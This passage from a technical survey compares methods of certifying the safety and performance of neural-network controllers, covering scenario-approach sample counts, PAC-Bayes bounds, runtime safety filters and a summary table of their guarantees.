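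The cart also has four state variables but would be a harder case. Its runs have up to 1,000 steps instead of 40, its force varies continuously, and each disturbance has infinitely many possible values, whereas Katz and colleagues require a finite number of outcomes. For the quadrotor, dividing each variable into only ten intervals would give $10^{12}$ cells.

Sampling can also produce probabilities for individual starting states. *State-Based Confidence Bounds for Data-Driven Stochastic Reachability Using Hilbert Space Embeddings* (2020) computes them from data for a cart-pole system over 600 steps, treating the neural controller as a black box.

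### The scenario approach

Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi developed a method that needs no separate test. An engineer draws $N$ random scenarios, finds the best design that meets the requirements in all of them, and derives the guarantee from those same scenarios.

The simplest case has a fixed policy and one number to choose, the highest reward bound that holds in all $N$ runs. Only the lowest-scoring run determines this bound. In a convex problem with $d$ decision variables, at most $d$ scenarios determine the best design, and removing any of the others would not change it. Campi and Simone Garatti proved in 2008 that the chance of a violation probability above $\varepsilon$ is then at most

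$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}$$

This is the probability of fewer than $d$ violations in $N$ runs when each run has a violation probability of $\varepsilon$. Optimising $d$ variables therefore takes as many scenarios as a test that forgives $d-1$ violations. For $\varepsilon=\delta=1\%$, the numbers are:

| Decision variables | Scenarios needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 459 |
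| 2 | 662 |
| 20 (the 19-weight cart network and $\gamma$) | about 3,180 |
| 4,546 (a cart network with two layers of 64 neurons, and $\gamma$) | about 470,000 |

Training on 470,000 scenarios would take an extremely large amount of computation with SMC-ES. Even then the theorem would not apply, because training a neural network is not a convex problem. Later versions of the theory drop the convexity requirement and use the number of scenarios that determined the result, counted after the optimisation. They still assume that the scenarios are a random sample, and $\Sigma$ is not a random sample once it contains counterexamples.

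A separate test avoids this difficulty because the weights are already fixed when the tester draws the scenarios. The test therefore needs 459 clean runs whether the policy has 19 weights or 4,545. It requires a second set of simulations, and the policy may fail, but with a simulator both are usually minor burdens compared with training.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes theory also derives a guarantee from the training data, but without counting weights. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) It applies to a probability distribution over policies, from which the controller draws a new set of weights for each run. The engineer chooses a first distribution $P_0$ before seeing the training scenarios and then trains it into a second one, $P$. In *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018), the bound for costs between 0 and 1 is

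$$C_{\text{new}}(P) \le C_{\text{train}}(P) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}$$

The bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of $N$ independent training scenarios. The two costs are averages, one over new scenarios and the other over the training set. The KL divergence measures how far training has moved the distribution from $P_0$, so a network with thousands of weights can have a useful bound if $P_0$ was already good.

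An evolution strategy suits this method because it searches with randomly perturbed weights. In *Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives* (2020), Veer and Majumdar used one to train $P_0$ for a simulated drone that flies between obstacles with a depth camera. They then drew a finite set of policies from $P_0$ and used convex optimisation on separate training environments to choose how often the drone should use each policy. With 4,000 environments and 99% confidence, the bound on the average cost was 21.55%. The average in 5,000 new environments was 18.43%. *Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (2020) uses an evolution strategy to minimise the bound itself.

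The 21.55% bounds the average penalty per flight, not the collision rate. The penalty is 0 if the drone lasts the full 12 seconds and 0.5 if it crashes halfway, so the bound would allow 43% of flights to crash halfway. Majumdar and colleagues bound the collision rate itself, for a simulated ground vehicle. With 100 training environments, their bound was 17.8% and the estimated true rate was 8.7%. With 10,000, the bound fell to 9.6% and the estimated true rate to 8.3%.

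If no policy drawn from $P$ fails in any training scenario, a tighter form of the PAC-Bayes theorem would need about 860 scenarios to establish a 1% limit on the failure probability when $P$ equals $P_0$. Each unit of KL divergence between them adds about 100. The zero-failure SMC-ES test needs 459. PAC-Bayes therefore makes most sense when scenarios are scarce, as with a collection of real objects for a robot to grasp. When new scenarios are easy to obtain, testing is simpler and often gives a tighter limit. Treating Veer and Majumdar's 5,000 new environments as a test would have limited the average cost to about 20.6% by Hoeffding's bound.

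PAC-Bayes can also allow for a change in the scenario distribution. For the ground vehicle, Majumdar and colleagues used 5,000 environments to obtain a bound of 19.7% that holds for every distribution within a stated KL divergence of the original. In one such distribution, with larger obstacles, the estimated collision rate was 8.2%.

### Adding a safety filter to a certified policy

A runtime safety filter checks each command before it reaches the motor. If the command satisfies the barrier condition, the filter passes it on unchanged. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest command that does. This requires a barrier function $h$ that always leaves at least one permitted command, and a model that predicts how each command will change $h$.

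A filter does not preserve an existing certificate, because the network and filter together form a different policy. This policy can be less safe than the network alone. Suppose the cart's pole leans outwards and the network drives the cart outwards to get underneath it. A filter that uses the braking formula above and ignores the pole would brake the cart, keeping it on the track but letting the pole fall. Even a filter that enforces every safety limit may slow the machine so much that the policy earns less than $\gamma$.

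Part of the certificate does carry over. In a run where the filter never intervenes, nothing changes. If $p$ is the original violation probability and $r$ the probability that the filter intervenes at least once in a run, then

$$p_{\text{with filter}} \le p + r$$

A safety filter that almost never intervenes does little harm, but it also prevents few failures. The practical solution is to put the filter in the simulator before training and test the controller and filter together. If the barrier proof covers every starting state and the same simulator, including its disturbances, safety is already certain in that simulator and the test only has to establish the reward.

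On a real machine, how well the filter works depends on how accurate its model is. The residual policies that Cao and colleagues tested illustrate the risk. They had no filter, but they relied on an inaccurate model and crashed.

### The guarantees side by side

In this table, "error" means what can still go wrong when the model or the sampled distribution is correct.

| Method | Scope of the claim | Model needed | Kind of error | Scaling |
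|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical certificate | Share of scenarios from one distribution, up to the horizon | A simulator to run | Violations up to $\varepsilon$, and a wrong pass with probability up to $\delta$ | Number of runs does not depend on dimension or weights |
| Lyapunov or barrier certificate | Every state in a region, with no time limit | Equations and limits on disturbances | No proof for some safe policies | 21 hours for the cart's four state variables |
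| Reachability | Every start in a set, up to the horizon | Equations and limits on disturbances | False alarms | Excess grows with horizon and dimension |
| Markov abstraction | Failure probability for each cell | Equations and outcome probabilities | Bounds that are too high | Ten days for four inputs; up to exponential in dimension |
| Scenario approach | Share of scenarios, for the optimised design | Random scenarios and a way to evaluate them | As for the statistical certificate | Scenarios grow with the number of variables; the basic theorem needs a convex problem |
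| PAC-Bayes | Average cost of randomly drawn policies | Random scenarios and a way to evaluate them | A wrong bound with probability up to $\delta$; single runs may fail | Depends on the distance from $P_0$, not directly on the number of weights |
| Runtime filter | Every state that its barrier covers | Equations, available during operation | Lost reward, and violations of limits that the barrier omits | Limited by the search for a barrier |
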